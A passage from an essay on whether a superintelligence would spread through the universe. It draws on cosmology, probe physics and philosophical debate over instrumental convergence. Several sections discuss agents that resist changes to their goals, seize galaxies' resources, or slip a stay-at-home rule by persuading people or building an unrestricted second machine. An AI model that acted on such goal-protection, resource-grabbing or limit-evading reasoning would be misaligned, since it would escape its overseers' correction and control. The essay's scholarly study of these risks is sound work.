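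Hopping probes would also get further. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, and Ord estimates that this can reduce its reach by up to half. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes, launched at 50 per cent of light speed, stop at 4 billion light years. A chain of probes that kept up that average speed would reach about 8 billion light years, and so about eight times as many galaxies. But hopping would involve thousands of generations of copies instead of two or three.

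Neither plan works unless machines can copy themselves from raw material, and Olson accepts that his model would need heavy revision if they cannot. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that humans cannot yet build such machines, but they see no theoretical reason why this should remain so. Olson's evidence that they are possible is insects, which he describes as flying machines that find resources and reproduce. Insects do show that physics allows self-replication, but they live among plants and other animals that have already done most of the chemistry for them, while a replicator on a bare asteroid would have to do all of it alone.

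The evidence on spacecraft is also partial. In 2022 Olson pointed to Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny craft to the stars at 20 per cent of light speed, as a sign that fast travel on a realistic budget was already in development. Starshot's craft would fly past their targets, so their success would support the assumption about launching but would not show whether a probe could stop or build anything.

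### The cost of waiting and the limits on talking

An agent with doubts about its probes could improve them before launch and lose little by waiting. Ord calculates that each year of delay shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in five billion. A million years of delay would lose 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, a hundred million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. A year of research would therefore be worth the delay if it made the probes faster by one part in five billion.

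Even a civilization with competitors may still have reason to wait, because a faster probe can overtake one that left earlier. Olson compares probes travelling to the nearest large galaxy at 50 and 51 per cent of light speed. The faster probes arrive about 100,000 years earlier, and their lead grows with distance, so a head start of a few centuries would not help the slower ones.

Once the probes have arrived, the expansion of space limits their contact with home. In his 2022 paper Olson extends the halfway limit on return messages to probes slower than light. He treats the total distance that light can still cover, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. A probe that travels at a fraction v of light speed to a galaxy at distance R uses up R/v of it, because light could have gone that far in the same time, and every later message between the colony and home uses up another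 R. With n messages,

$$\frac{R}{v}+nR = 16.6\ \text{billion light years}.$$

Light leaving home now could reach at most 16.6 billion light years, so probes spreading at half the speed of light could reach 8.3 billion. In the time probes take to reach a colony at distance R, light could travel 2R, and the colony's first message home must travel another R. The message can arrive only if 3R is at most 16.6 billion light years, so the colony must be within about 5.5 billion light years of home. That is two thirds of the probes' maximum distance, and a sphere with two thirds the radius has 8/27, or about 30 per cent, of the volume. The other colonies, about 70 per cent of the total, could never send a message home. If probes travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the fraction of colonies that can report home is 1/(1 + v)³. Close to the speed of light this falls to one eighth, so about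 seven in eight of the galaxies reached could never send a message to the galaxy that launched the probes.

Slower expansion would lower the proportion of colonies that can't report home, but only because it would reach fewer galaxies. It would not increase the number of colonies that can report home, since they could do so from up to 8.3 billion light years away if expansion were at nearly light speed, but only 5.5 billion at half that speed.

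Colonies in closer galaxies could exchange more messages with the Milky Way before the expansion of the universe cut them off. Olson calculates about 2,770 exchanges for a colony in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group at six million light years away, and about 70 for one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. Ord estimates that after roughly 150 billion years no probe or signal could leave the Local Group, though they could still travel within it without such a limit.

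### If dark energy is weakening

These horizons are correct only if dark energy keeps its strength forever. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has produced evidence that it may not. DESI maps galaxies and measures a preferred spacing between them, which dates from the early universe and is now about 500 million light years. The apparent size of this spacing at different distances shows how fast space was expanding at different times. The first year of data, published in 2024, suggested that dark energy is changing, and an analysis of three years of data in March 2025 slightly strengthened the evidence. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, compares the universe to a racing car that is still gaining speed, but less quickly, because its driver is easing off the accelerator.

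A weaker acceleration would not remove the limits, but they would disappear if the acceleration died away completely and the expansion continued. The size of space would eventually grow in proportion to t^(2/3), as it does when matter dominates, and the integral that sets the edge of the reachable universe would grow without bound. A probe that kept up its speed could eventually reach any galaxy, and any colony could send a message home, but each doubling of the distance would take eight times as long as the last. Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes would keep losing speed relative to the galaxies around them, so each could still cover only a finite distance unless it stopped and relaunched repeatedly.

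*Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) points out that if the universe's expansion accelerates forever, it creates a horizon that conflicts with predictions of string theory. This gives physicists a theoretical reason to welcome a temporary acceleration.

The expansion could also reverse, and a collapse would eventually destroy everything an expanding superintelligence had built. *Mapping the Cosmological Expansion* (2008) includes collapse among the possible fates of the universe, along with an expansion that slows down for ever. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted one model of dark energy to DESI's data and other measurements, and found a 93.8 per cent preference for a future change that may end in collapse. That percentage applies only within their model. DESI observes the past, and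 models that fit the past equally well can predict different futures.

The evidence that dark energy is weakening is suggestive but falls short of a discovery. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery, while three correspond to a chance of about 1 in 400 that a fluke would look this strong. In the 2025 figures reported in Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, DESI's data alone differ from constant dark energy by 2.3 standard deviations. Adding measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow raises this to 3.1, and adding exploding stars as well gives between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the catalogue used.

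That spread matters because the strongest results need several kinds of measurement to agree. Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee compared DESI's distances with those in the Pantheon+ catalogue and found that the two fit together poorly. When they allowed for the mismatch, the sign of change became much weaker and the data were again compatible with a constant, as mosregtoday.ru's *Иллюзия новой физики* reports. They do not claim to have refuted DESI. In August 2026, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* reported that a 2026 result had moved part of the evidence back towards the standard model.

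Cosmologists still disagree about whether dark energy is weakening. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by the result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge says that the team claims a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fluke, and that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, since a calibration error could produce a misleading signal that is not a fluke. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either, but that alone does not show that dark energy is weakening.

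DESI completed its planned five-year survey in 2026, having mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and according to tportal's *Najveća 3D mapa svemira bi mogla slomiti modernu kozmologiju* it will keep observing until about 2028. Centrum.cz reports that the full five-year analysis is expected in 2027. A superintelligence could easily wait for much better measurements before choosing between direct launches and hops, since even a thousand-year delay would put only about one galaxy in five million out of its reach.

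## The case for stopping at enough

A superintelligence has no reason to send out probes, even if they take few resources to build, unless it can use what they would bring. With a small share of the Sun's power, it could run a civilisation, cure its diseases and go on thinking for billions of years, and few of the projects people care about would need more energy. Many storytellers send the machine on to the next star anyway because they assume it is ambitious.

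In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that intelligence need not come with an urge to dominate. The two seem linked to us because our ancestors used their intelligence to survive and to get ahead of one another. Artificial intelligence did not evolve, so it has no survival instinct from which such an urge could grow. According to the newsletter Turing Post, they also argue that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Business Insider reported that LeCun later told the Financial Times that the link fails even among humans, and gave Albert Einstein as an example. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), similarly complains that stories of AI seeking to dominate project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

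This is a good reply to the films that Horgan sorted under power, but Bostrom would agree with most of it, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. Omohundro's chess robot takes other people's computers because they help it win, though its goal is not to rule anyone. The case for stopping therefore needs goals that a galaxy's resources would not help achieve.

### Limits of amount, place and time

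In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin looks for such goals by asking what it means for an action to help with a goal. One common answer is that the action makes success more likely, and Sharadin argues that this must mean more likely than some alternative action would. For example, whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this comparison gives us reason to fear him only if those are his only two options.

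In the same way, taking a vast amount of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but a superintelligence will rarely face that choice. The worrying comparison is between a vast amount and a moderate one, and Sharadin thinks that for a great many goals the vast amount would be no more helpful. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. If he wants to be middle-class, a vast fortune would defeat the purpose.

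One reply is that most of a superintelligence's goals will take more resources than buying a stick of gum. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work whatever the goals are. A better reply starts from the words "right now". Suppose Sharadin wanted to own a stick of gum for ever. A dollar would still buy it, but he could lose it to thieves, fire or eventually the death of the Sun. The larger fortune could pay for a guarded vault near another star, which would make success slightly more likely, so by Sharadin's own test it would help. Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips keeps checking them for the same reason. Sharadin suspects that such reasons for wanting more are usually extremely weak, in which case even a small drawback would outweigh them.

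A limit on time is more effective. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, since either would delay the milk. Now consider an agent that cares about everything on Earth, but only for the next hundred years. A probe flying at 80 per cent of the speed of light reaches a star at distance d, in light years, after d/0.8 years. Anything it sends home takes at least another d years, so it can help only if

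$$\frac{d}{0.8}+d\le 100,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d\le 44\ \text{light years}.$$

That sphere contains roughly a thousand stars, out of more than a hundred billion in the Milky Way. If the agent cared only about the next nine years, even the nearest star would be too far away.

Limiting an agent's concern to one place does much less by itself to curb its expansion. Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet still has a reason to take billions of galaxies, because its concern for that planet never ends. Limiting how much an agent wants can also allow a great deal of destruction. An agent that needed exactly one solar system would spare the rest of the galaxy, but it might take the Earth apart.

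### Scruples and changes of mind

Thorstad argues that the instrumental convergence thesis tends to merge separate claims. Power may be useful to agents with many different goals without all of them pursuing it, and even if they do pursue it, they may stop long before permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people who want money also stop long before robbery. Similarly, Gallow says that becoming a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

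Some people reply to Gallow that gathering resources would have little downside for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about its desires. A machine that loves calculating pi might hate to take time away from it, however little energy the gathering used. But if the machine can copy itself, one copy can keep calculating while another builds probes.

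The scruples Thorstad describes are a better reason not to rob a bank than not to exploit a galaxy, because a bank robbery has victims. A mind that cared deeply about people could strip a lifeless galaxy without hurting anyone. It would stay at home only if it objected to disturbing matter for its own sake, and even then only if it objected just to causing the disturbance itself. If it objected to such disturbances whoever caused them, it would have a reason to go out and guard other worlds. Olson sees this problem in any human philosophy that opposes cosmic expansion. A single probe launched by someone else would undo a thousand years of restraint, so he thinks committed opponents would have to send their own probes, which would use as little as possible and keep everyone else from settling.

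Expansion takes so long that an agent's goals might change along the way. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that a rational agent must protect its goals. It argues that neglecting the means to a goal is irrational only while the agent has that goal, so an agent that abandons the goal is not being irrational in this way. Bostrom thinks agents do have a reason to protect their goals, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants now if it still wants it later. But he lists exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others can trust its promises, or drop part of a goal that takes up more storage than it is worth.

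The LessWrong post *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by one of the three philosophers, quotes the objection that AI systems may well judge the whole future by the values they have now. Such an agent would resist a change of goals for the same reason a loving parent would refuse a pill that causes indifference to children. Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep their desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between two prizes, and can first swap its desires for new ones that would make it take the first prize. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it prefers, and if it swaps, it gets a third outcome, the first prize with new desires. When each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, keeping its desires is the better choice two times out of three.

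The goal also has to last only until the probes launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes about 31 years to dismantle Mercury, and the probes would keep flying even if the agent that sent them dropped the goal the next day. Unstable goals would prevent expansion only if they changed within decades, or if the agent never planned that far ahead.

### How common such goals are

Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions, so a few goals that keep an agent at home do not refute it. Gallow therefore draws an agent's desires at random. He gives each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it satisfies the agent. The numbers are independent and have the same average. He proves that for any two actions in a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. On these assumptions, it is as likely to prefer calculating pi to launching probes as the reverse.

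Gallow finds two biases besides the agent's tendency to keep its desires. One is that the agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results mixes good and bad ones, so it is less often the best choice than an action with one certain result. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance.

The agent also tends to favor choices that lead to further choices, much as Turner and colleagues found. Gallow doubts that this amounts to seeking power, or even survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it lives. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a plan at random and sticks to it will probably play roulette.

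These results depend on how Gallow samples the desires. The value an agent places on one world is independent of the value it places on any other, so an agent that loves a world with a thousand paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to love a world with a thousand and one. Very few goals that anyone has, or would try to build, are like that. Goals usually follow a pattern, and in many of these patterns more of something is better. Gallow does not claim to know which desires AI systems will have, and ends by calling for more empirical work on the question.

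Thorstad objects to any use of goal counts to predict behaviour. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five challenges to the theorems, and his 2026 paper sets out three. One of the three concerns Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between for ever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If that predicted what an agent would do, adding Dreamland to its options would be an easy way to make AI harmless. Replying that a clever agent would see how similar these states are concedes that the number of options does not settle what it will do.

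A defender of the theorems could reply that Dreamland needs hardware to run on. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so the same counting favours a Dreamland the size of a galaxy over one the size of a star. This restores the reason to expand only for someone who still trusts the counting, and Thorstad's example gives good reason to doubt it.

Thorstad's other example is about how Turner and colleagues' proofs swap values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped he would be a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most ways of rearranging his values make him a criminal, but the longer list does not make him any more dangerous. Thorstad expects the same to be true of a superintelligence that learned its values reasonably well.

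He supports this partly by asking the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do with the power to act, and a system that refuses to hurt people might still mine other stars.

### An instruction to stay at home

If builders can limit a superintelligence at all, a boundary in space looks like one of the easiest limits to set. Olson makes this point against the idea that an AI would spread through the universe for instrumental reasons. He accepts that controlling a superintelligence is a serious problem, but argues that confining it to a small region of spacetime should be much less ambiguous than an instruction like "make everyone happy". A machine can measure distance and time, but people disagree about what happiness is.

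Bostrom's home-planet case shows how such an instruction could go wrong. An agent told to care only about the Earth still sends out probes to build computers and defences, because the instruction limits what it wants but not where it goes. The instruction has to limit what the agent does, for example by telling it to send nothing beyond the orbit of Neptune. Even then, the agent might persuade people to launch the probes, or design a second machine without the rule. A ban on causing anything to leave would be too strict, since the agent's radio signals and waste heat leave the solar system at the speed of light. Somebody would have to decide which effects count, which is harder than measuring a distance but probably still much easier than defining happiness.

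Olson's wording covers time as well as space, and the time limit deals with this problem better. An agent that cares only about results inside the solar system over the next nine years would gain nothing from another star, so it would have no reason to look for loopholes. But it would also have no interest in longer projects, which its builders might want.

Even a clear instruction works only if the agent adopts it as its goal. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded in training for opening chests with keys and also came to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Yet "open the chests" is about as easy to specify as a boundary in space. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. Still, Olson's argument shows only that the limit is easy to state, not that an agent would adopt it.

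Olson thinks adding a superintelligence makes little difference, because one can still ask why anyone would use it to colonise the universe. That is reasonable if its builders stay in control and all want the limit. But his point about a thousand years of restraint applies here too, since a single builder who left the limit out could undo the caution of all the others.

### Gambling a star for a billion

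With many goals, each extra star helps, but less than the one before. It is tempting to conclude that an agent with such a goal would eventually lose interest in expanding. To test this, suppose the agent has the resources of one star, R = 1. It can try to gain a billion more, with a probability p of losing everything, perhaps because its own probes turn against it. Let U(R) be how well its goal does with resources R, where U(0) = 0. The agent should accept the gamble if

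$$p<1-\frac{U(1)}{U(1{,}000{,}000{,}001)}.$$

| How well the goal does, U(R) | With one star | After a success | Highest risk the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1,000,000,001 | All but about one in a billion |
| R/(R + 1) | 0.5 | Almost 1 | About 50% |
| R/(R + 0.01) | 0.99 | Almost 1 | About 1% |
| The smaller of R and 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

An agent with the goal R/(R + 1) can never do more than twice as well as it does now, but it would risk its only star at odds slightly better than a coin toss. If the risk were one in a million, an agent would refuse only if it already had more than 99.9999 per cent of the best result it could ever get. Even that agent would expand for the small remaining gain if expansion had no risk or other downside. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not stop expansion, but a nearly satisfied agent will stop when expansion puts what it has at risk.

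Goals that treat total loss as infinitely bad are an exception. If U(R) is the logarithm of R, the agent will refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing when it has a safe alternative. But if failure left it with a thousandth of a star, it would accept a 75 per cent chance of failure.

Mixed goals are a more serious problem for the case for stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one unlimited want is enough to make an agent expand. Suppose one star fully satisfies all but one of an agent's wants, and that these satisfied wants are together worth 1 point. The remaining want adds a millionth of a point for each star, without limit. A billion stars would then add 1,000 points, and the agent would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of losing everything to try to get them. It would refuse a 1 per cent risk only if each star added less than about a hundred-billionth of a point.

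Builders who wanted a superintelligence to stay at home could try to make it easy to satisfy and averse to risk, so that it would rather keep what it has than gamble for more. Sharadin suggests that a universal basic income, paid to artificial agents as well as humans, could guarantee them all a moderate amount, though he does not claim that safety requires one. Such a guarantee might work because, as the table shows, an agent with the goal R/(R + 0.01) would rather be sure of one star than have a 98 per cent chance of a billion. If it trusted people to provide that star, they could secure its cooperation by giving it a tiny part of what it might otherwise try to take.

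The objection to such a design is that a satisfied agent may still spend resources to make sure it keeps enough. The table assumes that staying at home is safe. If it is not, an agent that needs only one star will choose whichever is less risky, staying or expanding. Guards, backup copies and distant outposts might all lower the risk, and a strongly risk-averse agent might be especially reluctant to keep everything it has around one star.

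A superintelligence's builders could tell it to accept any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but a plan that fills the galaxy with guards would also pass that test. They would need to add a small penalty for every unit of resources it uses, anywhere and by any means. It would then stop adding guards once the penalty for another one outweighed the reduction in danger. How far it would spread before then depends on how dangerous its surroundings are and whether it can trust its own guards.

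## The case for growing denser instead of larger

A superintelligence that wants to think more, or faster, can rebuild the matter it already has into better machinery without first looking for another star. Computers have improved largely because engineers packed smaller parts into the same space. Some writers expect advanced civilisations to keep making their machinery denser until they lose interest in the rest of the galaxy.

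### Smart's inward turn

John Smart makes the boldest version of this case in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space", where its machinery needs less and less space, time, energy and matter for each task. He calls this STEM compression, after the initials, and thinks it ends in computers about as dense as black holes, which are so compact that light cannot escape them.

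According to *The Transcension Hypothesis* (Nicholas, 2012), Smart begins by arguing that at each stage of history, the most complex activity has occupied a smaller region and had more energy flowing through each gram. Galaxies formed inside superclusters, stars inside galaxies, and life on planets around some of those stars. Humans then built cities, and computers within them. Smart considers exceptions, such as the spread of sea life onto land, to be temporary expansions. He therefore prefers to rank civilisations on the cosmologist John Barrow's scale, which measures how small a thing they can engineer. The scale runs from objects of their own size down through genes, molecules, atoms and elementary particles to the structure of space and time, according to Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI*.

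Smart then compares the universe to a living thing. Biological evolution is hard to predict, but an embryo develops along a predictable course. Identical twins differ in many small ways, yet they grow the same organs and age on much the same schedule. Smart thinks civilisations likewise differ in their histories but pass the same milestones, including the turn inward. He would consider a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space a developmental failure, and he expects such failures to be very rare.

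Smart is drawn to black holes for several reasons. Matter spiralling into a large one can release up to 50 times as much energy as nuclear fusion. Time passes more slowly near a black hole, so a mind there could watch galaxies merge in what seemed like moments, and meet other civilisations when their black holes merged. He also hopes that black holes produce new universes.

A civilisation that took this course would fall silent to outside observers. By the figures Nicholas reports, it would leak radio signals for about 200 years and could approach the density of a black hole about 400 years after that. It would have little reason to send messages on purpose, because replies would take too long for a conversation. Smart adds that mature civilisations might consider it wrong to send one-way messages, because these would make the receivers more like the senders and leave them with less to teach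 each other when they met.

Smart has evidence that computing has become denser and more efficient, but he assumes much of the rest of his argument. Universe Today reports that in 2016 he listed his assumptions, which include that life everywhere follows the same developmental pattern, that intelligence always moves to denser forms, and that the process stops at black holes or similar objects.

The comparison with embryos is especially weak. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has removed instructions that failed over many generations. A universe could acquire a developmental programme this way only if universes reproduced and passed on their features, which nobody has observed. In a 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams, Smart says his argument depends on our universe being a replicating system, and that a future science of networks may prove him right.

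His historical examples can also be read as showing that density and total size grow together. Cities are dense, but they take in food and metal from a wide area, and people built more of them as they spread over the planet. When transistors shrank, people made more computers.

### A city-state instead of an empire

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković reaches a similar conclusion without relying on black holes or a universal programme. He contrasts two simplified models. The "Empire-State" spreads through space for as long as it can, while the "City-State" stays in its home system and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and works on using its resources better. The City-State still watches the galaxy through tiny probes, and may fetch material from other stars without settling there.

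Ćirković's main argument is about motives. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many children and moved into empty territory. Digital minds would have no genes to pass on and could copy themselves whenever they liked, so he expects the urge to spread to disappear. He adds that anyone who explains human expansion biologically should accept this. But his argument, like LeCun and Zador's similar one about dominance, doesn't address the instrumental reasons for expansion.

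Ćirković also argues that a civilisation could live on its own star for much longer than people assume. Fusion turns less than one per cent of a star's mass into energy, and the gravitational field of the burnt-out remnant holds at least ten times as much usable energy. That weakens the claim that a civilisation must leave when its sun dies. But the same technique would also multiply the yield of every other star by ten, so other stars would still be useful.

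Ćirković doubts that interstellar expansion will ever be cheap, and points out that colonial empires on Earth probably cost more than they gained. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation is a better guide than this comparison, because colonial powers had to keep paying for ships and garrisons, while a self-replicating probe builds its successors from local rock. Ćirković's moral objections are harder to answer. Settlers might destroy alien life, and a force strong enough to conquer other worlds could be turned against its own citizens. But most star systems may be lifeless, and a superintelligence that is a single machine would have no citizens to threaten.

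A civilisation could also expand very slowly. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes a related proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, in which rapid growth cannot be sustained and a compact civilisation spreads at a negligible rate. Whether that rate is negligible depends on how long the expansion lasts. At a thousandth of the speed of light, the civilisation would still cross the galaxy in 100 million years, about one per cent of the galaxy's age.

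### Why a large mind is slow

Ćirković's strongest argument comes from physics. As a civilisation grows, messages between its parts take longer, and noise and limited bandwidth become bigger problems. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine's size limits how quickly the whole of it can respond.

| Size of the machine | Time for a signal to cross it | Crossings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One kilometre | 3.3 microseconds | 9.5 trillion |
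| The Earth | 0.04 seconds | 740 million |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 32,000 |
| The Milky Way | About 100,000 years | One every 100,000 years |

If each step of a thought needs information from every part of the mind, each step takes at least as long as a signal takes to cross the mind. A mind the size of the galaxy would have had time for about three such steps since our species appeared. Something that large could be a very large collection of minds, but they could not think quickly as a single mind.

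Energy sets another limit. According to a result in quantum mechanics called the Margolus–Levitin limit, a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to a completely distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a kilogram of matter, counting all its mass as energy. The greatest possible number of operations per second is

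$$\frac{2mc^2}{\pi\hbar}\approx 5.4\times10^{50}.$$

No practical computer would come close, because a kilogram of matter that used all its mass in this way would resemble a nuclear explosion.

The formula contains the computer's mass but not its volume, so compressing the kilogram would not give it more operations. It would, however, make it easier for the computer's parts to work together. At a volume of one litre, Lloyd's computer holds about 10³¹ bits, and each bit can change some ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine, so its parts have to work mostly on their own. Compressed into a black hole, the kilogram holds only about 10¹⁶ bits, but a signal crosses it in roughly the time one bit takes to change, so it can work as a single machine. It would also evaporate in far less than a trillionth of a second, though larger black holes last longer. Density therefore helps a mind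 whose parts must constantly exchange information, but leaves it with less memory.

### What it costs to stay cool

Heat is a problem for dense machines. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets the least energy that a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit:

$$E=kT\ln 2,$$

where T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the same energy erases a hundred times as many bits.

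A computer can avoid much of this energy use by working reversibly, which means keeping enough information to run each calculation backwards. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that even a reversible computer must erase bits when it corrects errors or prepares fresh memory.

They also give a formula for how hot a spherical civilisation becomes. If it uses power P, has radius r and has no other source of heat, its temperature is about

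$$T=\left(\frac{P}{4\pi\sigma r^2}\right)^{1/4},$$

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. A sphere as large as the Earth's orbit that used the Sun's whole output would settle at about 390 kelvin. With a radius of one kilometre it would reach 4.8 million kelvin, which would destroy any known material, and each erasure would cost about 12,000 times as much energy.

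Smart treats density and efficiency as parts of one trend, but here they conflict. A mind should be small to get answers quickly, but large, cool and slow to get the most computation from a fixed supply of energy.

A very large black hole might ease the conflict by absorbing the heat. Sandberg and colleagues note that such black holes are now far colder than the background radiation. One as heavy as a billion suns would have a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. This gives some support to Smart's interest in black holes, though a computer could use one as a heat sink without becoming nearly as dense. The nearest black hole of more than a million solar masses is at the centre of the Milky Way, about 26,000 light years away, so a civilisation looking for the best place to compute would have a reason to leave home.

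### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation might save its energy until the universe has cooled. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through a hot summer. In this scenario, an early civilisation would spread out, take control of enough raw material, and then shut down most of its activity.

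The wait for the lowest temperature would last about 1.4 trillion years. By then, the expansion of space will have cooled the background radiation below a faint glow that the accelerating expansion produces, which stays at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. At that temperature, each joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can at today's 3 kelvin. The mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

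Sandberg and colleagues accept that real machines would gain less from waiting. At the lowest temperatures, a civilisation might need 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from a single erasure. Their more realistic design runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, and the background radiation should cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. By Landauer's formula, the same energy would then allow about 300 million times as many erasures as it does today. A civilisation would still have a strong reason to wait, provided it had to release its heat into the background radiation.

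Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool before it computes. Today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. A civilisation can run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, use the work to erase bits, and put the resulting disorder into the cold object. The energy stays in the two objects, so the civilisation can still exploit the temperature difference between them and the sky later. Erasing bits does use up negentropy, which measures how far the objects are from complete disorder. But one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature, so a colder universe wouldn't let the civilisation erase more.

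Waiting starts to pay only when everything the civilisation controls has reached the same temperature. Suppose this common store has heat capacity C and is x times as hot as the background, measured in kelvin. The number of bits the civilisation can erase is then

$$N=\frac{C}{k\ln 2}\,(x-1-\ln x).$$

For a store at 300 kelvin, the bracketed term is about 94 when the background is at 3 kelvin and about 9,990 when it is at 0.03 kelvin. A civilisation that started at once and kept using each small further drop in background temperature would get almost nothing beyond the first 94, while one that waited would get more than a hundred times as much.

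Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, a civilisation could postpone the wait by building large insulated containers around parts of the background radiation. As space outside cooled, each container would provide a new temperature difference to exploit. Even inert matter would do for building them, so the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation another reason to control as much matter as possible. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model is simple, and that the benefit of waiting might vanish in a more realistic account of the far future.

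Their criticism is convincing about when to compute, because the original argument works only if the background is the only place to put waste heat. The two papers agree about whether to expand, since both describe a civilisation that first gathers resources over a large region. Nine years after arguing against the empire, Ćirković co-wrote the original paper, which assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources.

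### Many dense minds

Dense computers still need matter and energy. Under Lloyd's formula, two kilograms of matter can do twice as many operations per second as one, however tightly the matter is packed. A perfect computer around the Sun would make the Sun more valuable, but building one around any other star would make that star more valuable too.

A civilisation can also build many dense computers and let them work separately. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish goals that a civilisation's parts can pursue in parallel from those that require the whole system to update before each new step. If the aim is to create happy lives, a computer near another star can do so without waiting for messages from home. Even the calculation of pi divides up well, because a formula can give a distant digit in base 16 without the digits before it.

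Some aims need one fast mind. A superintelligence might want to follow a line of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, or to have a unified experience as rich and rapid as physics allows. Adding matter from another star to its thinking core would eventually make the core larger and slower. Distant matter could still supply fuel, backup copies or defences, and a fast thinker would use up its local fuel sooner than a slow one.

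Such a mind might find the outside world unbearably slow. If it thought a million times faster than a human, a probe's five-year flight to the nearest star would feel like five million years. Nicholas describes this growing boredom with the universe as one reason to turn inward. But Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilisation could slow its thinking or pause until the probe's results arrived.

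A large mind could also be slow. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a supercluster of galaxies. If matter lasts for 10³⁴ years, as they suppose, there would be time for about 10²⁵ crossings. A mind with no deadline might accept the delay, as long as gravity held its galaxies together.

A civilisation whose goal requires keeping everything in contact could even have a reason to visit distant galaxies and bring their matter back. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could increase the mass of its supercluster about 2,700 times this way, although moving the matter would use up more than 90 per cent of what it could reach. If it could not use thin gas and dark matter as fuel, the total would be at least a hundred times smaller. The civilisation would end up dense, but only after its machines had taken apart a large part of the reachable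 universe.

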